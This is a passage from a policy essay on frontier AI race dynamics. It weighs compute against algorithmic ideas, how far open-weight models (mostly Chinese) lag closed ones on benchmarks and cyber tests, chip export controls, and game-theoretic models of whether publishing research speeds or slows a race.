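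The early critics had given hardware some thought. The original post gives Dr. Amoral a supercomputer and speculates that going from human to superhuman intelligence might take little more than simulating extra neurons. Sutskever mentioned hardware in his reply, and Bostrom treated it as one of the two possible bottlenecks. But Alexander missed how expensive the hardware would be, and therefore how few people would have it.

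His revision is reassuring about hobbyists and small firms, who cannot afford frontier training runs, but much less so about governments, some of which can pay for the supercomputer.

### Whether ideas or chips are scarce

If compute is the bottleneck, a leader that publishes its ideas gives away less of its lead. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by copying. Copying does happen. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less compute.

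Epoch AI still judged that copying was probably not enough to close the gap. Even a follower that understands an idea on the day it appears still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader advances in the meantime. Rich laboratories also learn from what poor ones publish. Epoch acknowledges that its evidence is limited.

Parrack (2026) applied similar reasoning to countries in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He argued that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that the American research lead of a few months matters less. He used this to argue that the United States has room to slow down, but it is also relevant to publishing, because a country that published all its research would lose its research lead but keep its advantage in compute.

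He considered the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States cannot. If five American companies split the American total equally, each would have less than twice as much compute as a Chinese programme that could use China's whole stock. With so small a difference in compute, a company's unpublished ideas could make up a large part of its lead.

The evidence that ideas matter more comes from a leading developer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Kaplan's colleague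 Sam McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and that publishing the figures put it at a competitive disadvantage. If Anthropic is right about its efficiency, part of its advantage comes from methods that others lack, and it would lose that part by publishing them.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because developers need compute to find out which ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how researchers propose ideas and write tests, which then run on compute. It uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. On that formula, a laboratory with ten times the research compute and the same labour would progress about 2.8 times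 as fast.

Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went on training the models it released. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released.

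A published idea can save a follower a great deal of compute. If a follower could learn exactly what works from OpenAI's publications and skip everything else, a $5 billion programme would cost it about $500 million. The true cost would be higher, since no paper contains every detail and a follower with different data or chips would have to run some tests.

Denain and Wu checked whether followers save in this way. Those that do should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs, because they need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent, though this figure is too low because the estimate still counts the research spending on Hailuo. Denain and Wu called the evidence inconclusive because it covered only three companies and had wide margins of error.

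Alexander's revision is therefore more convincing when the leader publishes weights than when it publishes research. Someone who downloads a model gets the result of the experiments but little of what the developer learned from them, and so has trouble building the next model. A full account of the methods, including the failures, would transfer much of that knowledge.

The benefit of a published technique also depends on the reader's compute. Many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explained in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A university that reads about such a technique gains little, while a government with a large cluster gains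 nearly as much as the developer that invented it. Withholding ideas therefore protects a lead most against rivals with comparable compute, which for most civilian developers are other large companies and a few states.

A leader that publishes nothing still gives its followers some help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argued that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker models to distil from (by training their own models on the outputs). Publishing therefore helps rivals only to the extent that it teaches them more than they would have learned anyway.

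### Publishing when someone controls the chips

If chips are scarce enough, control over them could replace the lead as the source of time for safety work. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presented as a recommendation rather than a forecast, is built around this idea (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

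*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a system in which, roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. Each side could then spot work that worries it and propose a ban.

Bostrom feared a close race because the leader could not pause without losing. Under the treaty everyone pauses together, so nobody needs a lead, but the plan depends on knowing where the chips are. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that publishing algorithms was supposed to be safe under the plan because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worried that Anthropic's figures undermine this, since a frontier model that needs fewer than 10²⁶ operations might fit on an unwatched cluster. Another user replied that Anthropic's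 statement covers most of its models and that the strongest may have needed more.

The worry would apply most to a secret military programme. If new ideas keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous system, a state could hide a large enough cluster and take the ideas from research published under the treaty. Publishing everything under such a treaty is safe only as long as inspectors can find clusters faster than researchers reduce the size needed.

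### Open now, closed later

A developer can try to get the benefits of openness early and avoid the drawbacks by closing its research later. Sutskever proposed this in a January 2016 email to Musk, giving recruitment as the reason to share everything in the short and possibly the medium term.

Bostrom argued that withholding research today might not preserve a laboratory's lead, because if dangerous AI is far off, the research will have spread by then anyway. His January 2017 slides recommended "openness for now" while leading groups developed the ability to withhold science and algorithms until sharing them was safe.

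It is hard to know when to stop publishing. A laboratory that stops does not regain its old lead, because its readers keep what they have read. The gap then grows only as fast as the laboratory's new work outpaces theirs. If a leader is level with its followers when it stops publishing and then works a quarter faster than they do, it needs two years to get six months ahead, the lead required in Bostrom's example of a late control method. If it works twice as fast, it needs six months. A leader that waits until its systems are visibly dangerous may therefore stop publishing too late to build the lead it needs for a pause.

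Developers do switch between open and closed releases, though usually for reasons other than danger. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay in July 2024 calling open-source AI the path forward. By April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to release its next model closed, with open versions to follow eventually. Baidu, a Chinese company, moved from closed to open and cited the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival that had released its weights. Both decisions were largely about competition, and neither followed a test of whether AI had become dangerous.

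Bostrom also noted that if going from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a laboratory that starts open gives up the option to switch later, which a closed one would still have.

A believable promise to share would lower enmity, because rivals who expected some of the benefits even if they lost would have less reason to put speed before safety. Bostrom pointed out that openness does not amount to such a promise if the laboratory can reverse it. Rivals know that the laboratory is most likely to stop publishing just when its work becomes valuable, so it may give up part of its lead without making them any less afraid of losing. A binding commitment to publish would be more convincing, but the laboratory could not then stop publishing when it needed time.

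The slides suggest getting around this by keeping the science private if necessary and making a credible commitment to share the benefits and the influence. Sutskever also distinguished sharing the science from sharing its benefits when he interpreted the "Open" in OpenAI's name, although nothing in his email bound OpenAI to share the benefits. Bostrom's list of ways to align developers' interests included owning each other's stock, joint research ventures and pledges of collaboration. Companies can do all of these, but armies cannot buy shares in each other, and a company's pledge to foreigners may be worth little once its own government has taken it over.

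## What changes when the open developer is the follower

OpenAI's founders hoped to lead and publish at the same time, and Alexander's Dr. Good also publishes while in the lead. In 2026, however, the main open developers are Chinese companies behind the frontier. A follower that publishes its weights gives everyone further back a better model than their own, but it cannot give away frontier capabilities it has not reached.

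Suppose a civilian follower is six months behind the leader and a military programme is two years behind. If the leader publishes its best weights, the programme has a frontier model as soon as it can run one. If the follower publishes instead, the programme moves up to six months behind, and the leader is still six months ahead of everyone. But the leader can no longer keep a capability out of circulation for long. It can withhold a model only until the follower releases one as good, and even that delay affects only those with no other route to the capability, as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

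A follower's release can also make the leader less careful, even if the lead stays the same. In the Armstrong model, the leader's safety level is limited to its lead divided by the follower's enmity. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9. A civilian follower at 0.6 with an enmity of 0.5 limits the safety level to 0.6, while a military programme at 0.2 with an enmity of 1 would limit it to 0.7. The civilian follower's limit is lower, so it applies, and the risk of disaster is 0.4. If the civilian follower publishes and the programme rises to 0.6, the leader faces a more hostile rival at the same distance. The limit then falls to 0.3, and the risk rises to 0.7.

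Unlike the original model, this example lets enmity differ between teams. It also assumes that a downloaded AI model makes the programme a real contender, which is plausible only if the state has the chips and researchers to build on it.

An open model can do damage even when it is well behind the frontier. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

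### How far behind the open models are

Testers call an open model six months behind if a closed model first did as well on the same test six months earlier. The estimated lag depends on the test and on what counts as doing as well.

Epoch AI's broadest measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones, from May 2026, uses an index that combines scores from many standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule is generous to open models, which count as having caught up if they score higher in just 5 per cent of the resampled data sets. If Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag would be six months. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months from January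 2023 to October 2025.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, measures only hacking ability. Models tried 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others needing ten years' experience in security. They also attacked simulated computer networks, including "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, and one released nearly seven months before it on "The Last Ones". UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Its internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months.

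The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart, covers more subjects. In May 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind. In July CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to a closed model from December 2025 overall, and to one from February 2026 in hacking.

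Epoch has since added two narrower results. In September it tested whether models could reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and in October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered hacking.

| Published | Tester | Type of task | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Best available each day | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
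| July 2026 | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Attack on a network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Best available | about 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

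The table lists DeepSeek V4 Pro as both five and eight months behind, depending on the test, so the choice of test matters about as much as the choice of model. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that DeepSeek V4 did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's report suggested. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to measuring the gap with any single number, because that doesn't show which capabilities the open models cover.

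Moonshot, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It immediately topped a ranking for web page code, the first Chinese model to do so. American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that lead gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

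But that ranking reflects which results people prefer. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that Kimi K3 got only about 39 per cent right on a set of very hard mathematics problems, far behind the leaders. A week after the release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in hacking too. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

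A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in ability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. On Epoch's index, the best open models trail the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind. He wrote that the number of months had fallen "but the months are denser now", meaning that faster progress fits more improvement into each month.

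### Why a gap in test scores is not a military gap

These tests leave out much of what determines military strength. One of them, The Last Ones, has no defenders, sets off no alarms and includes a deliberate way in. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If attempts were independent, an attacker free to make ten attempts with Kimi K3 would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a defended network, the first failure might alert the victim, so the more reliable model would have a much larger advantage.

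Repeated attempts are also cheap with some open models. UK AISI estimated that a long run on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts would not help on steps the model can never complete, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as closed models seven months older.

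The gap also depends on who is using the closed model. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap in hacking may therefore be smaller than the measured one for a foreign programme that can reach only the public version of a closed model. An agency with special access from the developer can use the model's full measured ability.

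Armed forces then have to put the models to use. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) describes agencies struggling to keep up with models that improve within months. In July the US Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month it told them to ignore the order for now. If an army takes a year to install a new model, a six-month lead in the laboratory may make no difference in the field. An opponent could even be ahead with an older model it adopted sooner.

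The real gap between open and closed models is larger than the published one, because Epoch can score only models with enough public results and leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons. The state gets some of these models before the public does. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, was using Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was ordering the removal of the company's products. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and another closed model made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen.

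Unreleased models could also make China look weaker than it is. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Beijing is moving towards a system in which companies release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities face a security review, and the most sensitive models stay inside the country. The more closely China follows that policy, the less its open models will reveal about what its military can use.

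### Why followers publish their weights

A company whose model is second-best gives up less by publishing it, because it could not have charged the top price anyway, and it can gain users. According to a July 2026 podcast transcript from Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, Chinese models have around 90 per cent of the capability of American ones for a fraction of the cost, and openness has let them catch up in worldwide use.

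Users also improve the open developer's models. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes how wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026 outsiders had built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The leaders learn from the followers as well, since Chinese laboratories have developed design and training methods that are now standard in the industry.

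Open release helps a company that is short of chips, because users run the model on their own hardware or rent someone else's. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve customers while training their next model. After the attention DeepSeek received, they also see open release as a way to attract investors and staff.

Of the follower's motives for releasing its models openly, putting pressure on the leader's prices matters most for the race. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists five explanations for China's strategy, including undermining the revenue of the leading American laboratories, low training costs and international prestige. If a free model is good enough for most work, the leader has to cut its prices or lose customers. It then has less money for compute, and its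 lead should shrink even if nobody has copied its best model.

Reasonable evidence supports the first part of this argument. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. According to *美超六成AI词元用在中国开源AI模型 美国寻求自研替代方案*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told Bloomberg that over 60 per cent of the AI tokens used in the United States go through Chinese open models. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.) The same report cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, in which Chinese models account for 89 per cent of American companies' spending on open models, with Kimi alone at 61 per cent and Meta's Llama at 7 per cent.

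The damage to the leader's research budget is harder to find. Open models are cheap, so 60 per cent of tokens may be a much smaller share of spending. Menlo's figure covers only spending on open models, so it does not show how much business closed models have lost. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and the company's spending on compute was still rising quickly in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese open models may have slowed Anthropic's growth, but they had not visibly left it short of research money.

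A company with lower profit margins may cut safety work before it cuts the training of its next model, especially if it fears losing customers. Price pressure would therefore not necessarily make the race safer by slowing the leader.

### What holds a follower back

Chinese laboratories have far less compute than American ones. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders think this deficit puts China about two years behind. China's open models trail by less than that, partly because of distillation from stronger models. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute China's low training costs to distillation and efficient design.

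Distillation requires a leader to copy, so it can bring a follower close to the leader but cannot by itself put it ahead. thezvi thought Kimi K3 was partly distilled, and judged it further behind in pre-training than in the later stages that shape a model's behaviour. Pre-training is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from a company with good researchers and too few chips.

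American export controls restrict which chips China can buy, but Chinese laboratories have been able to use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

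If Moonshot released a new model every year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. If each new model still arrived as far behind the frontier as before, the company's average lag would grow by roughly three months, and by up to six just before a release. The lag would grow more if Moonshot also had less compute for each model.

Chip controls may slow Chinese laboratories down while also making them keener to publish their models. A company without enough chips to serve its customers has more reason to let them run the model themselves. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their hardware for. Cheung and Wang describe Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its constraints.

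Beijing may limit how capable a model can be before its makers have to keep it closed. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) recounts that the day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping gave a speech calling both for encouraging open source and for monitoring and emergency-response systems to keep AI secure. The government will have stronger reasons to restrict Chinese laboratories if they reach the frontier.

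### The American response

Williams's September 2026 warning about cheap open models and Michael's remarks in December were both mainly about adoption. Michael said that the United States would become dependent on Chinese open models if it had none of its own, and he supported American open models as a cheaper option for companies than closed ones.

Others concluded that Washington should regulate less. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that the White House adviser David Sacks called the model's success "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the AI race. He cited a ranking for web-page code, which is weak evidence about a race for military power.

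In July more than a hundred companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting open weights. According to Alexander's summary of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, supporters argue that bad actors will get open models whatever the law says, and that defenders should have them too. They also see open weights as the only kind of AI that users can really own. The first argument applies strongly to foreign militaries, because an American ban would leave Chinese models online while removing the American models that compete with them.

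The case against open models is that nobody can cut off a criminal or a hostile state that has downloaded one. Alexander wrote that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Few people were openly calling for a ban, though some officials in the Trump administration leaned towards one because of China. Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, said it supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sell the chips or computing that open models need, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

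Alexander was somewhat reassured by the closed models' lead, which he put at about six months. If the leading companies learn to control their systems, they will have that long to warn everyone else and prepare before an open model is equally capable. UK AISI likewise treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

Supporters and critics of open models disagree about how much these models help defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls this argument overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

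How American open models affect who leads depends on how good they are. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scores about 141 on Epoch's index, and two days later the closed GPT-5, which scores 150. OpenAI had released open weights, as a follower would, while keeping its place at the front. But Alibaba had released an open model the month before that scores about 146, so gpt-oss-120b was not the best free model available. An American model that only matches the best Chinese one gives foreign programmes little they cannot already download, though it could reduce dependence on China. A clearly better one would be more likely to win users back from Chinese models, but it would also give every follower part of the American lead.

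## What happens when everyone shares and when only some do

Bostrom expected openness to make the race closer and therefore more dangerous. In November 2026 the economist Li Gan reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, developers that publish everything slow down, because none of them can get ahead. But this result holds only if every developer publishes, so it does not apply to a race that includes a secret military programme.

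### Why developers race in Gan's model

Three developers go through what Gan calls the takeoff, the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on research into stronger models. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

The developers compete for a commercial prize, and finishing early improves the odds of winning it. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who tie with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three finish together. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake.

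Delay makes a catastrophe less likely because safety knowledge builds up month by month. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. The results depend heavily on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. If it didn't, there would be no reason to slow down, because delay would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous systems.

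Two forces make each developer go faster than would be best for the three together:

- **The contest for the prize.** A developer that finishes earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. The group gains nothing from this, since one of them will win the prize anyway.
- **The ignored risk.** A developer that speeds up endangers the stakes of all three, but it counts only the danger to its own.

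Gan measures these forces by how much danger a month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Danger is counted in points of hazard, each equal to one percentage point of monthly risk, added up over time. Under a common rule that set the same research share for everyone, the delay would be acceptable if it removed 0.25 points, enough to make up for getting the benefits a month later. A developer that ignores the harm to the other two would require 0.75 points. The race adds another 7.5, so a racing developer refuses to wait unless the month removes about 8.3 points.

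| | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, assumed the relative size of the prize, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose to spend half their compute on research. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, so the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The rule also has to bind everyone. In the model one developer's restraint achieves much less, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race.

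### Why publishing everything could slow the race

Now suppose that each developer publishes every finding about capabilities as soon as it has one. Gan's Proposition 3 states that they will then choose the same pace as under a common rule, even though nobody makes them. The argument has four steps:

1. All the developers work from the same findings, so they advance together and finish on the same date.
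2. A developer that does more research brings that date forward for everyone. Its chance of winning the prize stays at one in three, so the contest gives it no reason to hurry.
3. It can no longer finish a month earlier by itself. It has to bring all three forward by a month, and accept all the extra danger that this creates.
4. It therefore weighs the whole of the added danger against the benefit of finishing earlier, just as a common rule would, and settles on the same pace.

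For example, suppose that bringing all three developers forward by a month adds 0.6 points of hazard, and that each would accept up to 0.25 points to finish a month earlier. If they work separately, a developer that speeds up alone adds only 0.2 points, so it goes ahead even without a contest. If they share everything, speeding up brings all three forward and adds the full 0.6 points, so it holds back.

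Sharing might also make research more productive by sparing developers from duplicating each other's work. In the model this would not change the result, because each developer would do less research and the overall pace would stay the same. The proposition fixes only the total amount of research, so one developer could do most of it while the others waited.

Bostrom distinguished between a general rule of openness and one developer's choice to be open. A general rule reduces what everyone can earn from a discovery, so developers may invest less in research, and he could not tell whether progress would speed up or slow down. If only one developer publishes, its rivals can still profit from their secrets, so he thought progress would probably speed up.

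### The assumption that separates the two views

In the Armstrong model, teams of equal capability drop all their precautions, because taking slightly more risk than the others is enough to win. In Gan's model, developers that share everything are also equal, yet they are as careful as they would be under a common rule. The results differ because a developer in the Armstrong model can still get ahead once everyone has the same knowledge, while one in Gan's model cannot.

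A team in Armstrong's model can get ahead by skipping safety work, and so can Alexander's Dr. Amoral. Gan rules this out by fixing safety spending at 5 per cent and assuming that everyone who shares finishes on the same date. Gan's model also gives every developer the same compute. In reality, a developer with far more chips could use a shared finding sooner and win the prize.

Publishing narrows the gap between developers, which makes racing more tempting as long as one of them can still pull ahead, and the temptation disappears only when none of them can. Moving from secrecy to partial openness could therefore increase the danger, even if complete openness would reduce it.

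In practice, developers leave much of their research unpublished. Gan points out that a developer that publishes late has a head start until it does, and that private research gives developers a reason to hurry again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

The closest real proposal to universal sharing is the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to open all their AI research. Cotra likes the idea because rival researchers could check whether a company was following the rules. She also acknowledges that governments would have to force companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

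### One programme that reads and does not publish

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what can happen when one programme does not share. A pool of open civilian developers makes discoveries worth 10 units of capability a year and publishes them all. A secret military programme takes half a year to absorb each one, so it starts 5 units behind. It also makes its own discoveries, worth 3 units a year, and keeps them secret.

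The secret programme gains 13 units a year and the pool gains 10, so the gap shrinks by 3 units a year and the programme passes the pool after 20 months. The programme produces less than a third as much research as the pool, but it gains faster because it has the pool's discoveries as well as its own.

The result changes with the delay, with how many of the programme's discoveries the pool has already made, and with how much of the published work the programme has the chips to use:

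| Change to the illustration | Programme's yearly gain on the pool | Programme passes the pool after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 units | 20 months |
| It absorbs published work in three months | 3 units | 10 months |
| It absorbs published work in a year | 3 units | 40 months |
| Half its own discoveries repeat the pool's | 1.5 units | 40 months |
| All its own discoveries repeat the pool's | 0 | never |
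| It can use 80% of new published work | 1 unit | 60 months |
| It can use 70% of new published work | 0 | never |

A longer delay only postpones the moment when the programme passes the pool, but the pool may reach its goal before then. In the original illustration, the programme would still be behind if the pool reached its goal within 18 months. Overlap and a shortage of chips can keep the programme behind permanently.

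The illustration treats discoveries as separate pieces that a programme can add together. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats capability more like a ladder that every programme has to climb. In this model, the follower does its own research and also closes a fixed share of the gap each month by copying the leader. Copying helps less as the gap narrows and stops helping once the follower draws level, so the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone.

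On the ladder, a programme that adds 3 units a year by itself would never pass a pool that adds 10. If it closed about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month by copying, as Gan assumes, it would settle about 5.5 units behind, or roughly six and a half months of the pool's work.

Real research probably has some features of both. A training method discovered in secret may work well combined with published ones, which favours the secret programme. But a larger community will already know, or soon discover, much of what a small team finds. Overlap is likely to be lowest in areas that civilians neglect, such as specifically military uses, so a secret programme could be ahead there while remaining behind in general capability.

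### Slowing down while someone else does not

The pool kept up its pace in all of these cases, but the developers in Proposition 3 become safer by slowing down. If the pool in the illustration slowed from 10 units a year to 2, the programme would pass it in less than six months. The programme would also overtake the pool on the ladder, because its own 3 units a year would exceed the pool's 2.

Gan's two papers use the same model of the takeoff, so their numbers can be compared. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a rival country that starts six months behind and whose own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. To be sure of staying ahead, the leader has to use about 0.86 per cent of its compute for research. Under Proposition 3, open developers would use only 0.06 per cent. A leader that stopped research completely would lose its lead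 after 12 months, and one that used 0.5 per cent would lose it after about 20. The open developers would therefore fall behind between 12 and about 20 months in, years before the end of their 69-month takeoff.

Developers that knew about the rival would probably slow down less, because they would again be in a contest they could lose, which is the condition Proposition 3 removes. If they did not know about it, they might carry on slowly and lose their lead without noticing. Complete openness among civilians therefore makes the race safer only if the secret programme is too weak to catch up, or if someone can persuade it to join.

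### Whether a military programme would join

The secret programme in the illustration gets 10 of its 13 units a year from the pool. If developers could exclude it, it would fall to 3 units a year, so it would have a strong reason to contribute. But developers cannot withhold work from one programme while publishing it to everyone. To threaten exclusion, they would have to share only within a closed group of contributors, which would also shut out the public.

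Another approach is to share the gains instead of the research. Bostrom expected sharing the gains to weaken the motive to race. In the Armstrong model, a promise that halved enmity would offset losing half the lead. In Gan's model of competing developers, an agreement to split the prize equally has the same effect as removing the contest, and lowers the risk from 75 per cent to 12 per cent without anyone publishing their research.

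Such a promise is much harder to make to an army. Companies can divide money, but a state may mainly want the security of being stronger than its rival, and two rivals cannot both have that. Bostrom thought early openness might help make a promise credible if it created a lasting norm or commitments that developers could not easily abandon. But an army would still have to trust a foreign government to respect that norm or those commitments.

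### Technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, proposes a different kind of bargain. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons. In the paper's model, two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries, one of which will eventually lead to a transformative system that gives its owner a large advantage. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

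Under the bargain, the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, they go back to racing. While the bargain holds, the leader is certain to reach the transformative system first, and the follower gets useful technology without paying for research. There are also fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting.

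Whether both sides accept depends on the gap. In one numerical example:

- If the follower is one discovery behind, it refuses, because it has a good chance of winning the race.
- If it is two behind, both sides accept.
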